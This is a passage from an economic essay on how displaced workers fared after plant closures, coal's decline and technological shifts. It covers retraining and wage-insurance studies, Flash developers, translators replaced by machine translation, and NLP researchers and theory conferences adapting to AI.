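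The studies also measure different outcomes. Half of Jacobs and Canedy's index measures the change in pay and half measures the change in routine work, with zero meaning no change and 1 the best possible result. The average score was 0.05, and nearly all of it came from pay. Suppose a customer service worker takes a course and goes back to similar work at $9,000 a quarter, while a matched worker who took no course earns $7,000. Hyman and his co-authors would record a gain of $2,000 a quarter, but Jacobs and Canedy would record no move away from routine work.

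Going back to the same industry is not necessarily a failure. Displaced factory workers in Pennsylvania lost much less if they stayed in their old industry than if they left manufacturing. Moving to less routine work also does not always make people safer from AI. A data-entry clerk who becomes a legal assistant, for example, enters a job in which generative AI can do many of the tasks. Jacobs and Canedy accept this and say they are measuring resilience to the older kind of automation. Hyman and his co-authors attribute the recent gains mainly to people who moved into occupations less exposed to AI, and to a lesser extent to courses that taught skills for working with it.

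The higher figure also needs caution. A gain of $3,000 a quarter is $12,000 a year, twelve times the average in the randomised trials, from courses that cost much less. Matching can only account for differences that appear in the records. Caseworkers decide who may train, and Hyman and colleagues consider those decisions partly a matter of chance. But a caseworker who meets two people with identical records may well choose the keener one. The August 2025 version also included only people with earnings in every quarter it examined, three before the programme and three after, so it left out everyone who trained and found no job. Jacobs and Canedy's index has a similar gap, which they think inflates their results.

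The state of the job market probably explains part of the rise since 2020. Employers were short of staff in those years and may have hired people with new certificates whom they would have ignored in 2012. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015), a review of more than 200 studies from many countries, however, found signs that programmes did better when jobs were scarce. The disagreement matters a great deal for AI, because mass layoffs would send people to job centres when few firms were hiring.

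The Harvard Gazette (2025) lists customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks among the most common exposed occupations in the sample. Most of the trainees were not programmers or translators. They earned an average of about $40,000 a year before the programme, in 2010 dollars. A short course can more easily help a cashier move to a better-paid job than help an experienced professional match their previous salary.

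### Apprenticeships

Jacobs and Canedy found that apprentices, who work for an employer while they learn, had the highest success rate. Only 2 percent of the training in the federal system is apprenticeship, and less than 10 percent involves paid training on the job. Holzer also considers apprenticeship promising and underused in the United States. He says the contract solves the poaching problem because the employer pays lower wages during training, while the worker gets a job and some prospect of a raise.

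But apprentices have a job from the first day, and employers have already picked them from among the applicants. Both advantages would produce good results even if the training taught them little. Roodman and Massenkoff left apprenticeships out of their review, so the evidence for them is weaker than for the best sector programmes.

Governments can expand apprenticeship quickly if they pay for it. France more than doubled its number of apprentices in five years, to a million, with large subsidies for each one. Rachel Lipson, a former adviser to the Biden administration whose work Workshift describes, warns that such subsidies may pay for training that firms would have provided anyway. Most of the growth was in higher education, which suggests it mainly helped young people. A displaced worker of 50 with a mortgage would find it harder to live on a trainee's wage.

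### Wage insurance

Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US federal programme for people who lost their jobs because of imports or because production moved abroad, normally required them to train and paid them extended unemployment benefits while they did. Workers aged 50 or over could instead choose wage insurance, which did not require training. If they took a job that paid less than their old one, the programme paid up to half of the difference for up to two years.

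*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) used the programme's age limit in place of random assignment, much as the study of Sweden's job security councils used the one-year service rule. It linked programme applications to census records for 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms and compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50.

Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work and would hide part of the effect. The economists therefore looked at workers whose firms had applied for trade assistance but whom the Department of Labor had turned down. These workers faced the same change in disability rules but could not get wage insurance. If employment at 50 rose by 6 percentage points among approved workers and fell by 4 points among rejected workers, for example, the effect of wage insurance would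 be 10 points.

Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years after the layoff. Over four years, it raised earnings by more than $18,000, not counting the insurance payments, a gain of about 26 percent over the average of $68,630 earned by people just too young to qualify. These figures cover everyone eligible, whether or not they claimed, because the promise of a payment can change how a person looks for work.

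Most of the gain came from going back to work sooner. Eligible workers spent about 1.26 fewer quarters out of work over the four years. The payment makes a lower-paid offer easier to accept and gives people a reason to search harder. Returning early may also protect them from the worse offers that employers make to the long-term unemployed.

The economists found no evidence of lower wages in the new jobs. Critics had feared that the subsidy would push people into poor jobs and leave them there when it ran out. The economists also found no sign that workers used the two years to get established in a growing industry, as supporters had hoped they would. Eligible and ineligible workers were equally likely to change industry, and equally likely to move house. Many people may think 50 is too late to start again in another field.

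By the fourth year, the effect on employment had disappeared. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of the programme in Virginia, suggested that wage insurance and training may have similar effects in the long run. This fits the way the programme worked, since many of the people just under 50 were in classrooms while the older ones were already earning, which may explain some of the early difference. Hyman, Kovak and Leive's model of job search suggests that the results of their later study do not depend on how generous the alternative was, but that study never compared wage insurance with no help at all.

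Wage insurance saved the government more in unemployment benefits and raised more in tax than it cost in payments, even on cautious assumptions. If the government taxes additional earnings at 20%, for example, an extra $18,000 per eligible worker brings in $3,600, before any saving on benefits.

Earlier schemes abroad did less well, apparently because of their rules. A Canadian trial offered people 75 percent of their lost pay for two years, but only if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks, and many could not. Germany offered workers over 50 half of their lost pay in the first year and 30 percent in the second, but they had to apply before starting the new job, and few did. The American scheme had no such deadline for finding work, and its effects were about the same in areas of high and low unemployment.

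The programme was small, and the Department of Labor stopped certifying new groups of workers for it in July 2022, when the programme's legal authority lapsed. If a government offered wage insurance to every displaced worker, many more people would hurry to apply for the same vacancies, and some would find work sooner at the expense of others. Hyman and his co-authors note that their cost calculation leaves this out. Wage insurance also pays nothing to workers who cannot find a job, which is a serious weakness in a town where the main employer has closed.

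## 1980–2020: places that lost their main industry

General Motors shut its assembly plant in Janesville, Wisconsin, on December 23, 2008. Nearly 3,000 of its employees lost their jobs that year. ProPublica's *Rare Agreement* reports that mass layoffs at suppliers and other local firms brought the total above 5,000 in and around the town of 63,000 people. When a new hospital opened there in January 2012, it received 13,000 applications for 350 jobs. Wage insurance supplements the pay of people who take lower-paid jobs, so it could do little for most of those applicants.

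### How a closure spreads through a town

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and Structural Unemployment* (1986), a report for the US Congress, notes that local labour markets struggle to absorb many similar workers at once, even in good times. Suppose employers around a town hire 20 machine operators a month. At that rate, 40 operators laid off by a small firm could all find work within two months, but 2,000 laid off by a large plant would need more than eight years, even if nobody else applied. Meanwhile, employers can offer less pay or ask for more experience.

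Displaced workers spend less, so shops and restaurants lose business and lay off their own staff. After steel and car plants in Buffalo, New York, closed or made large cuts in 1981–82, more than half of the area's displaced workers had worked at small businesses, especially shops.

House prices also tend to fall, because many people want to sell and few want to move in. A family that owes $100,000 on a house now worth $85,000 must find $15,000 before it can leave. Young renters can leave more easily, and when they do, the town loses customers and future staff. In a review of European coal regions, the NewClimate Institute (2022) found that recovery depends on attracting new firms and keeping young and skilled people. This is hardest in rural areas with poor transport and schools.

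New technology was not the main cause of decline in the Ruhr, Britain's coalfields, Janesville or Appalachia, but their experience still shows what a place faces when thousands of people lose similar jobs. Automation alone may do less harm than these places suffered, because a plant that automates often stays open, keeps some of its staff and goes on buying from local firms.

### The Ruhr's slow retreat from coal

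In 1957 coal, iron and steel provided about seven in ten jobs in the Ruhr, in western Germany, and hard coal mines employed about 473,600 people. *How to avoid unjust energy transitions* (Arora and Schroeder, 2022) attributes the later decline mainly to cheap imports and to oil and natural gas, which replaced coal. Machines also reduced the number of miners needed per tonne, but did not make German coal cheap enough to compete. Public subsidies kept mines open long after they stopped being profitable.

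By 2007 about 24,000 miners were left, according to the World Resources Institute's *Germany*. The number had fallen by an average of just under 6 percent a year over those fifty years. If 5 percent had left each year without being replaced, about 36,000 would have remained, so attrition could in principle have achieved most of the reduction. But whole mines closed at particular times, and the companies also moved men to other pits and retired many of them early.

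In 2007 the coal companies, the unions and the federal and state governments agreed on how to close the remaining mines. Miners gave up wage increases and shared out shifts to avoid layoffs, and those who had worked for at least 20 years could qualify for early retirement. The last mine closed in 2018, after the subsidies ended.

The NewClimate Institute found that support for workers in Europe's coal regions limited the rise in poverty and unemployment but mostly failed to move people into secure new jobs. Careers advice was generally poor, and governments relied heavily on early retirement whether the closures were fast or slow. Miners who retire at 50 do not count as unemployed, so unemployment rose less partly because people left the workforce.

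The state government also built universities in the Ruhr, starting with one in Bochum that opened in 1965. These helped the region shift towards services and research, though they probably did more for the miners' children than for the miners. *Lessons from Germany's hard coal mining phase-out* (Oei, Brauers and Herpich, 2020) recommends that other coal regions combine help for the unemployed with investment in infrastructure, universities and research. The advice is sensible, but nobody knows how the Ruhr would have fared without its universities, so their effect on jobs is much less certain than the effect of the agreements to avoid layoffs.

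### Britain's hidden unemployment

British coal also faced competition from imports, oil and gas, but the government largely decided how fast the state-owned pits closed. After the miners' strike of 1984–85 failed, most of the pits shut within about ten years. The Regional Studies Association's *Labour not learning from its mistakes* (2025) blames the closures, together with attacks on the unions and the welfare state, for forty years of deprivation.

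Fewer people in the coalfields were claiming unemployment benefit in 1995 than ten years earlier, but Times Higher Education reported that September that many former miners had registered as permanently sick or taken early retirement. Official unemployment in pit villages was 10 to 15 percent. Christina Beatty and Steve Fothergill of Sheffield Hallam University estimated that the real rate for men could be 30 percent if it also included the permanently sick, early retirees and people on government training schemes.

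Sickness benefits paid more than unemployment benefit, which gave men a reason to claim them, but the claims were not necessarily dishonest, because mining damages backs and lungs. A man with a bad back may find a desk job where employers are short of staff, but not where they can choose among dozens of healthy applicants. *The persistence of hidden unemployment among incapacity claimants* adjusts for differences in health between areas and estimates how many claimants would have had jobs in an economy with full employment. The number was lower than in the early 2000s but still substantial, and it was highest in older industrial areas and some seaside towns.

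*State of the Coalfields 2024* (2024) counts almost 600,000 people on out-of-work benefits in the former coalfields, one in six of those aged 16 to 64. The employment rate would match the national average if another 90,000 residents, about 2.5 percent of that age group, had jobs. Someone who was 25 in 1984 turned 65 in 2024, so most of these claimants cannot be miners who lost their jobs in the 1980s, and the shortage of work has lasted into the next generation.

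Quickly closing the pits saved money on subsidies but moved part of the cost to the benefits system. Beatty and Fothergill argue that the loss of industrial jobs raised welfare spending for decades, and that later benefit cuts then hit the same places hardest. The Regional Studies Association puts the cuts in the coalfields at £32.6 billion between 2010 and 2021.

Many miners in Germany and Britain left the workforce instead of changing occupation. In the Ruhr, unions and employers had agreed the terms in advance, so miners could plan for retirement, whereas many British miners had to prove they were too ill to work.

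### Janesville's retrained workers

Falling sales did more than technology to close the Janesville plant. General Motors had just announced the largest annual loss in the history of the car industry. The plant made large SUVs, which sold badly when petrol prices jumped in 2008, and the financial crisis then cut car sales overall. Trade also played a part, since a local company that made the plant's seats had moved some work abroad.

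Blackhawk Technical College, a two-year college in the town, responded by adding 88 classes. Local employers already advised it on its courses. ProPublica's *Inside the Janesville Data* explains how the journalist Amy Goldstein and two labour economists linked the college's records to state records of earnings and unemployment claims. They compared 1,740 displaced workers who had started courses between the summers of 2008 and 2010 with about 28,000 people from the same two counties who had claimed unemployment benefit but had not gone to the college. Axios' *Retraining isn't a clear answer to lost jobs* (2018) gives some of the figures below.

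| Year to June 2011 | Retrained at the college | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Had work | 61.3% | 71.8% |
| Had earnings in every quarter | About one-third | About half |
| Quarterly pay of those with work | $3,348 | $6,210 |
| Fall in pay since 2007 | 36% | 8% |

This comparison does not show that the courses did harm. The researchers did not know the education levels of people in the larger group. That group was also more than five times as large as the number of people who had lost jobs in the mass layoffs, so it probably included many who had been out of work only briefly. Goldstein reported that the two groups had earned about the same before the recession, but the figures in Axios imply that those who retrained had earned about a fifth less. 2011 was also early to judge the courses, since a large study of federally funded training had found that trainees fell behind at first and caught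 up after a few years.

Still, three results suggest that the main problem was a lack of jobs. People who had trained in the fields that local experts considered most promising were no more likely to have work than the other students. Graduates were no more likely to have work than dropouts, although some had dropped out because they found a job. And the hospital had wanted people with experience; its head of personnel, who sat on the college's governing board, knew of only three laid-off workers retrained at the college among the 350 new staff.

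While some displaced workers studied, others may have taken the few vacancies. "Training doesn't create jobs," Anthony Carnevale, an education economist at Georgetown University, told Goldstein.

Even workers who retrained successfully could lose much of their income. Mike Vaughn, a union officer at the seat factory, earned almost straight A's in human resources and found a job in that field in Janesville, at about half his old pay. Houlihan's *No Quick Fix for Lost Jobs* reports that among former workers of the appliance maker Maytag in Galesburg, Illinois, those who retrained had slightly lower family incomes than those who did not, and only a little more than half of the retrained workers found work in their new field.

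Janesville also tried to attract employers. By late 2012 the county had prepared three business parks for new firms, but they were still largely empty. A planned medical isotope factory was to bring more than 100 jobs, in 2015 at the earliest.

### Teaching miners to code

Fuel prices caused most of the recent decline in coal mining in the Appalachian mountains of the eastern United States. A worldwide glut began to depress the market in 2011, and by early 2016 prices had fallen by 75 percent, according to The Rural Blog (2016). Coal also lost customers to cheap natural gas. WGBH's *From Coal to Code* (2016) reported that more than 10,000 coal workers in Kentucky had lost their jobs since 2008 and that fewer than 6,000 miners remained.

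Two businessmen in Pikeville, Kentucky, founded a software company called Bit Source in 2014 and advertised for former coal workers. Nearly 1,000 people applied. The company hired ten and spent 22 weeks teaching them to program, while a Labor Department grant and other funding paid their wages, according to Good News Network. Nine were still there in 2016. Two of them had become lead developers by the time of a later profile, Kentucky to the World's *Bit Source Rewrites the Code in Coal Country*. One had managed maintenance for a coal company, and the other had operated machinery underground and was already studying computer networks when he applied.

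Mined Minds, a non-profit founded by two technology consultants, offered a free 16-week course in Pennsylvania and West Virginia, followed by a paid apprenticeship. One of its founders, Amanda Laucher, said every graduate found a job. In June 2017 the Appalachian Regional Commission, a government development agency, awarded $1,489,945 to a coding initiative that would use Mined Minds. The grant summary in MuckRock's *FOIA request for Mined Minds Contract/s (Appalachian Regional Commission)* called Mined Minds "a proven software development training organization".

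By that December, Mined Minds said it had trained about 85 people, according to the Associated Press' *Appalachian Software Training Program Sued* (2017). The television station KDKA found that only two miners in Pennsylvania had finished the course and were working in computing (*Retraining Program For Miners Sued*). Both worked for Mined Minds, and one was Laucher's brother.

More than two dozen people started a coding class in Beckley, West Virginia, some after quitting their jobs. About ten were left near the end and one formally graduated, according to *Promise of Coding Careers Dissolves in Coal Country*, a New York Times report reprinted in Pulse Uganda. The graduate later delivered takeaway food. Former students sued, alleging fraud. Laucher denied having promised to pay people during the course and said the programme kept its promises to those who finished. She also blamed the region's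 "poverty culture" for slow progress.

One difference between the two schemes was teaching quality. Mined Minds students in Beckley said they were usually told to look up the answers to their questions on Google. Bit Source also hired people before training them and took on only as many as it expected to employ, while Mined Minds recruited first and had to find jobs afterwards. Bit Source could choose the best one in a hundred applicants. Its record shows that some coal workers can become good programmers, but it employed only about one person for every thousand who had lost a coal job in Kentucky.

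### Committees of managers and workers

The Office of Technology Assessment recommended another kind of local help, used in Canada since 1963, which begins inside the plant before it closes. When Canada's federal Industrial Adjustment Service heard of a large layoff, often within a day, it offered to help managers and workers set up a committee to find new jobs. It supplied an independent chairman, often a retired businessman, and paid half of the committee's costs, or sometimes all of them. The members asked other employers and unions about vacancies, including unadvertised ones. They knew their colleagues' abilities and could recommend them personally. The committee usually dissolved after about a year.

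In the United States, Ford announced on 18 November 1982 that it would close its assembly plant at Milpitas, California, the following May. Within four days a manager and a union leader were running a committee together. Staff explained benefits to each worker individually and tested anyone who wanted to take a course. They held reading and arithmetic classes in the plant, scheduled around the shifts. Other employees searched the area for vacancies. Workers could take a new job before the closure without losing their severance pay.

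Johnson & Johnson's committee in Chicago relied more on contacts. Managers and union officers invited representatives of 200 companies and employment agencies to lunch, then wrote to 500 firms with short descriptions of the available workers. They received 200 replies within four weeks. The table compares these committees with two broader local projects, one in Buffalo and one in Downriver, near Detroit, that offered training and help with job search.

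| Programme | Result | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian committees | Jobs for about two-thirds of workers, except in deep recessions, at $171 per worker | None |
| Johnson & Johnson, Chicago, 1983 | 70% of hourly workers seeking jobs found them | None |
| Ford, Milpitas, 1982–84 | 83% of those seeking jobs found them, at $2,800 to $3,600 per worker | None |
| Downriver, 1980–81 | Re-employment rate 13 to 20 percentage points higher | Workers from two similar closures |
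| Downriver, 1981–83 | No gain | Similar workers |
| Buffalo, 1982–83 | In work 60% of the time instead of 30% | Similar workers |

Some of the people counted in the committees' high placement rates would have found work anyway. Milpitas, for example, was close to San Jose, where the economy was healthy. Many of those who found work also took a pay cut. Semi-skilled workers from Johnson & Johnson went from about $8 an hour to $6. At one Canadian firm during the early 1980s recession, two-thirds of those who left found at least one job, but 17 months after the layoff many had already left their first or second new job.

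Downriver and Buffalo provide better evidence, although neither assigned people at random. Their results also show that success is hard to predict. Downriver's gains disappeared when local unemployment reached 16 to 18 percent, yet Buffalo's project did well in the same national recession. The evaluators thought differences in morale and motivation between groups of workers might explain why Downriver's gains disappeared. They also noted that Buffalo had unusually experienced staff.

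Plant committees cannot easily reach the shop assistants and waiters who lose their jobs one or two at a time after a factory closes. Buffalo's project could reach them because it was open to people from hundreds of local employers. It also raised their employment, though by less than it did for workers from the large plants.

Starting help early at least increases the number of people who use it. At Downriver, half of the workers took part if services began before the plant closed, 35 percent if they began up to a year afterwards, and 17 percent after two years. It is less clear that notice alone raises pay. One study of closures in Maine found lower local unemployment where firms had given notice, but another study, of 30 closures, found no significant reduction in earnings losses. Neither accounted for the help workers received during the notice period. In 1988 Congress required large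 employers to give 60 days' notice of plant closures and mass layoffs, about a third of the notice that workers at Milpitas had.

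## 2010–2026: software developers, translators and researchers whose methods were replaced

On 29 April 2010 Steve Jobs, the head of Apple, published an open letter announcing that iPhones and iPads would not support Adobe Flash. Flash was then a popular way to build games, advertisements and animations for the web, and learning it well took months or years. Flash developers were still better placed than the car workers of Janesville, because they could sell their work to clients anywhere and demand for other kinds of programming was growing.

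### What happened to Flash developers

Many people in the industry thought Apple simply wanted more control over its devices. Flash had not lost to a better tool, and its decline was slow to start. Four months after the letter, the *Wall Street Journal* reported rising demand for Flash workers. Then Android phones dropped Flash too, and clients turned to HTML5, a web standard that could do much of the same work. In 2017 Adobe announced that it would end all support for Flash by the end of 2020.

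Horton and Tambe (2020), in *The Death of a Technical Skill*, traced the decline of Flash on a large online marketplace for freelance work, where clients label each job with the skills it needs. The number of advertised Flash jobs fell by more than 80 percent between 2010 and 2015.

As Flash jobs disappeared, the number of applicants per job stayed about the same, and so did hourly pay. Developers left Flash, and newcomers avoided it, about as fast as the work declined. Departures peaked only five months after the letter, when there were still plenty of Flash jobs. Among developers who still worked in Flash, average monthly hours of Flash work rose from about 40 to nearly 60.

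The economists compared 1,397 freelancers who had used Flash with 1,342 similar ones who had not. The Flash group's average hourly pay across all projects did not fall, but they worked about 10 percent fewer hours. The estimated drop in hours for someone who had worked only in Flash was about 20 percent. These specialists were also still sending out more applications years later.

MIT IDE's *The Case for Technological Reskilling* (2020) contrasts the developers' small wage losses with the drop in earnings of 15 percent or more that usually follows a mass layoff. The comparison makes the developers' losses look too small, because earnings depend on hours as well as hourly pay. A specialist who works 20 percent fewer hours at the same rate earns 20 percent less from the site. However, the estimates for hours are imprecise, and some developers may have found work elsewhere.

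Most of the group did not specialize in Flash. On average, Flash projects made up only a quarter of their recorded hours, so they had other work to fall back on. Unlike the displaced workers in Pennsylvania, they were freelancers on short projects, with no long-service pay or generous employer to lose.

### Why pay held steady in a dying skill

Horton and Tambe argue that developers take a job partly for what it will teach them. Suppose an experienced developer gets a quarter more done in an hour than a beginner, and so earns $25 an hour instead of $20. A newcomer who chooses a lasting skill earns $20 an hour in the first year and $25 in the second. If he chooses Flash and it disappears after a year, he has to start again elsewhere as a beginner and earns $20 in the second year. Ignoring interest, clients would have to pay him $25 in the first year to make Flash worth learning. An experienced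 Flash developer would then earn a quarter more than that, or $31.25.

Pay in a declining skill can therefore rise as long as clients still need some newcomers. If demand falls until they need none, experienced developers' pay can drop to $20, the amount they could earn as beginners in another skill. Horton and Tambe think Flash was closer to the first case. Their model assumes that everyone who leaves can find work in the other skill without lowering pay there. That was reasonable for web programming in 2010, but it would not hold if many skills lost their value at once.

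In 2017 they surveyed 186 former Flash developers who were still active on the site. About 65 percent had switched mostly or entirely to other technologies. The developers rated paid projects and online forums as the best ways to learn a new skill, and classrooms as the worst. On average, they said they bid about 40 percent below the market rate while a skill was new to them. At that discount, a developer who normally charged $25 an hour would work for $15, accepting lower pay while learning, as an apprentice does. Learning through paid projects works well where clients hire for small jobs and risk little on a beginner, but few people could learn a profession like nursing this way.

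On projects that didn't use Flash, a given percentage increase in Flash hours raised pay about two-thirds as much as the same increase in other experience. Developers who also knew general programming languages such as Java or C++ earned more per hour after the letter than those who did not, and those who knew HTML5 worked more hours. Those whose other skills were mostly in Adobe products lost hours. Aerospace engineers had faced a more severe form of this problem in 1970, when their whole industry was shrinking.

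The effects also differed by age, which the economists estimated from the year each developer left school. The oldest third clearly lost both hourly pay and hours, while the youngest third, if anything, gained. Younger developers also asked for more money to work on Flash than on other projects, but the oldest asked for about the same. The oldest had less reason to avoid Flash because they had fewer years left to profit from learning a new skill.

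Horton and Tambe (2025) suggest that employers could match older workers with legacy technologies, which still need maintenance. Programmers of COBOL, which dates from 1959, have earned good money this way for years. But the losses of the oldest Flash developers show that staying with an old tool is risky. Demand depends on how many clients keep their old systems running, and clients had little reason to keep Flash once browsers began to block it.

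### How fast technical skills date

Flash was one of many skills that employers stopped asking for. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) compared American online job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. In 2007, about 16 percent of advertisements for computing and mathematical jobs asked for at least one skill that was common then but had vanished or become at least five times rarer by 2019. In 2019, 47 percent of advertisements for these jobs asked for at least one skill that had been absent or very rare in 2007, compared with less than 20 percent in fields such as education and law.

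Employers also ask experienced workers for new skills. About 41 percent of advertisements for computing and engineering jobs asked for them, whether the job was for beginners or for people with more than twelve years' experience. In other occupations, the share fell from 29 percent for beginners to 24 percent for people with four or more years' experience.

Deming and Noray describe a career as a race between learning and obsolescence. In their model, a worker's pay after *n* years is proportional to:

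(starting skill + *n* × yearly learning) × (1 − share of tasks replaced each year)^*n*

Suppose a graduate starts with 100 units of skill and learns 6 more each year, for a total of 160 after ten years. If 1 percent of the job's tasks change each year, she ends up with the equivalent of 160 × 0.99^10, or about 145 units, compared with about 106 if 4 percent change. She learns just as much in the faster-changing job, but most of what she learns replaces skills that have become obsolete.

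Early in their careers, computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45 percent more than graduates in most other subjects, but by age 50 they earned only 33 percent more. The decline came from the jobs rather than the degrees, since the advantage grew with age among people with these degrees who worked in other fields.

Graduates in every subject earned much more at 50 than at 25, even when their earnings advantage shrank. The main figures compare people of different ages in surveys from 2009 to 2017 instead of following the same people through their careers. The model also leaves out the possibility that promotion works differently in technical jobs. Still, the pattern appears in several data sources and hardly changes when the economists account for academic ability.

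The model also predicts that the quickest learners will leave fast-changing careers, because their new skills become outdated too soon to justify the effort of learning them. Deming and Noray found some support for this. Graduates with high test scores were more likely than others to work in science and technology at 24, but no more likely by 40. Some technical workers may therefore avoid displacement by moving into slower-changing work before their skills lose their value.

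### Translators become editors

Technical translation was among the skills that had become obsolete by 2019, three years before ChatGPT. By then, machine translation had been reducing translators' work for about a decade. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became a phone app in 2010, and found that translators' employment did worse where people used the app more.

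Better machine translation also reduced demand for foreign-language skills in other occupations. Llanos-Paredes and Frey found this for every language they examined, including Spanish, Chinese and German. A Flash developer could switch to other programming languages that were still in demand, but a translator who looked for another job using her German found that demand for it had fallen there too.

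Michigan Public (2024) reported in June of that year that the predicted mass loss of translator jobs had not happened. Two years later, the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reported that translators' share of American employment had fallen almost 20 percent below its peak, and that their typical pay was, for the first time, consistently below the average for the whole economy. These figures cover only employees. Freelancers probably lost more, since the number of new translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's launch.

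The remaining work also changed. Many agencies stopped paying people to translate from scratch and hired them to correct machine translations, a job called machine translation post-editing. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, said that one big agency had paid $5 per minute of video and cut the rate to $1.50 for post-editing. He would have to edit more than three times as much video per hour to earn the same amount.

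To edit a machine translation carefully, a translator has to read the original and the machine's version together. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English, called this two or three times harder than translating, for half the pay. He has an obvious interest in higher rates, and no timed comparison backs up his estimate. Agencies assume that editing is much faster than translating, which may be true for rough work. If checking a page takes as long as translating it did, halving the rate halves the hourly wage.

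Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refused such work, and people with less skill were taking their place. Something similar happened to American inventory clerks, whose pay fell after computers took over the expert part of the job. But the number of clerks grew, while translators have become a smaller share of the workforce. One reason may be that some clients now accept the machine's version unedited.

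The newspaper report *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026) quotes a Chinese industry survey presented by Peng Tianyang, who runs a translation school in Beijing. Nearly 30 percent of translation jobs involved no human translator, and about 40 percent used post-editing. The number of people working in translation was still growing by 0.9 percent a year, but the industry's output had shrunk in 2025, so more people were apparently sharing less money. Peng pointed out that the output figure leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation, but their revenue does little for translators.

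*AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes how four translators responded to AI translation. Anna, who owns a translation company, concentrated on medical interpreting. Her firm takes in 600,000 to 700,000 yuan a year, not far below what it earned before the pandemic ended most in-person meetings. The second took a compliance job at a drug company and translates on the side for selected clients. The third also keeps translation as a sideline. The fourth, a gifted interpreter, moved to an operations job and interprets only occasionally.

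The two who did best combined language with knowledge of medicine or drug manufacturing. Specialising like this is sensible for an experienced translator but harder for a beginner. Clients now want people with years of experience, and the cheap, simple jobs that newcomers used to learn on have largely gone or pay very little. Training places are closing as well. The Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California, one of the world's best-known translation schools, will end its in-person graduate programmes in the summer of 2027. Many people blamed AI, though the school may have had other reasons.

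### Researchers overtaken by their own field

Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, helped invent the systems that made much of their own work obsolete. They had usually specialised in one task, such as summarising text or judging whether a review was positive. A large language model, trained to predict text, could do many of these tasks when given a few lines of instructions.

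Christopher Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tried OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 on problems from his students' dissertations. He told Quanta Magazine (2025), which interviewed 19 current and former researchers, that he could probably reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. Other researchers had the same shock when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. A week later, someone at a leading conference asked whether that conference would be the last.

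Few of the researchers interviewed lost their jobs, but many saw their research topics become obsolete. Thomas McCoy of Yale said that ChatGPT had eliminated entire types of research, whereas a rival's discovery would normally end only one project. Skill in building a separate system for each task lost the most value. Knowledge of how machine learning works remained useful, as did knowledge of languages and cultures that the models handled badly. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India became interested in problems that literal translation could not solve, such as a mathematics exercise about sharing a key lime pie, which means little to most children in India.

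Some people changed fields. Julian Michael, who had worked on measuring language ability, moved to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Nazneen Rajani's employer, the AI company Hugging Face, dismissed part of its research team and told her that to stay, she would have to work on building or adapting large models. She later founded a company.

Doctoral students were more vulnerable than their professors, because they had no permanent post and had committed several years to one topic. Some formed support groups. Liam Dugan, a student at the University of Pennsylvania, knew nobody who left, but he saw people become cynical and put in less effort. Julie Kallini, who began her doctorate in 2023, decided to learn the fundamentals of machine learning well instead of specialising in trends that might not last. Gilinsky had given engineers similar advice in 1971.

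Older researchers had been through such changes before. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023), based on interviews with 26 researchers between November 2022 and May 2023, describes a cycle in which a new method appears, researchers rush to apply it to every known problem, and they turn to studying its flaws once the easy results run out. Statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in this way starting in the 1990s.

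This history is reassuring, but it comes from people who stayed. Researchers needed at least three publications in the field to be interviewed, which excluded students who had given up early. One participant described colleagues from linguistics who left because they felt alienated by the focus on machine learning. Neither set of interviews shows how many people left or what they earned afterwards.

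The field was also growing quickly, which must have made the change easier to bear. In 2022, 17,829 people published in its main conferences and journals, up from 715 in 1980. By December 2023, Dugan felt there were more people at the conference than good research ideas.

### Who can afford to take part

The new methods made it easier to enter the field, though harder to lead it. Researchers told Gururaja and her co-authors that shared software had cut the time a new student needed to get started from six months to a few weeks. Professors could teach students with no background in computer science to build language applications. As a result, much of the technical knowledge that older researchers had worked hard to gain was no longer scarce.

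The most capable models needed more computing power than most universities could buy. OpenAI kept GPT-3's code secret and charged for access, and researchers disagreed about whether experiments on a company's product counted as science. One participant in the 2023 interviews feared that the field was creating "an upper class of AI", while everyone else built on models they could not reproduce. Even researchers at large technology companies felt they had too little computing power.

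One response was to build models that outsiders could examine. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, released OLMo, a fully open-source language model. Iz Beltagy, who worked there, compared such models to the Large Hadron Collider, a machine that physicists share because no single university could build one. Researchers can use an open model to study how training data affects behaviour, which a closed product does not allow, but they still need computers to train the next model.

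### New rules for theoretical computer science

By 2026 AI had become good at finding the kind of proofs that theoretical computer scientists write, which establish what computers can and cannot do efficiently. A published proof had been strong evidence that its author understood the problem, but now somebody could produce one without understanding it.

STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, adopted experimental rules for its 2027 edition, which its programme committee set out in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). An author may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The committee accepted the new technology and tried to keep a trained person in charge of it, as the printers' union had done with the Linotype.

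Submissions have roughly doubled despite the rules. The conference's public list showed 1,665 in November 2026, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. If every paper gets three reviews, reviewers must write almost 5,000 instead of about 2,400. The total might have been higher without the rules, though a cap of five restrains only the most prolific authors. Publishing the names may also discourage people from submitting work they cannot defend. The videos test understanding more directly, but an author can rehearse an explanation, and the format may favour confident speakers.

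Hiring committees have the same difficulty with long publication lists. *How Will We Judge?* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, discusses a proposal from a group of theory faculty. They urged committees to consider no more than three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. The limit would remove much of the reward for producing papers in bulk, and a good interview is harder to fake than a publication list.

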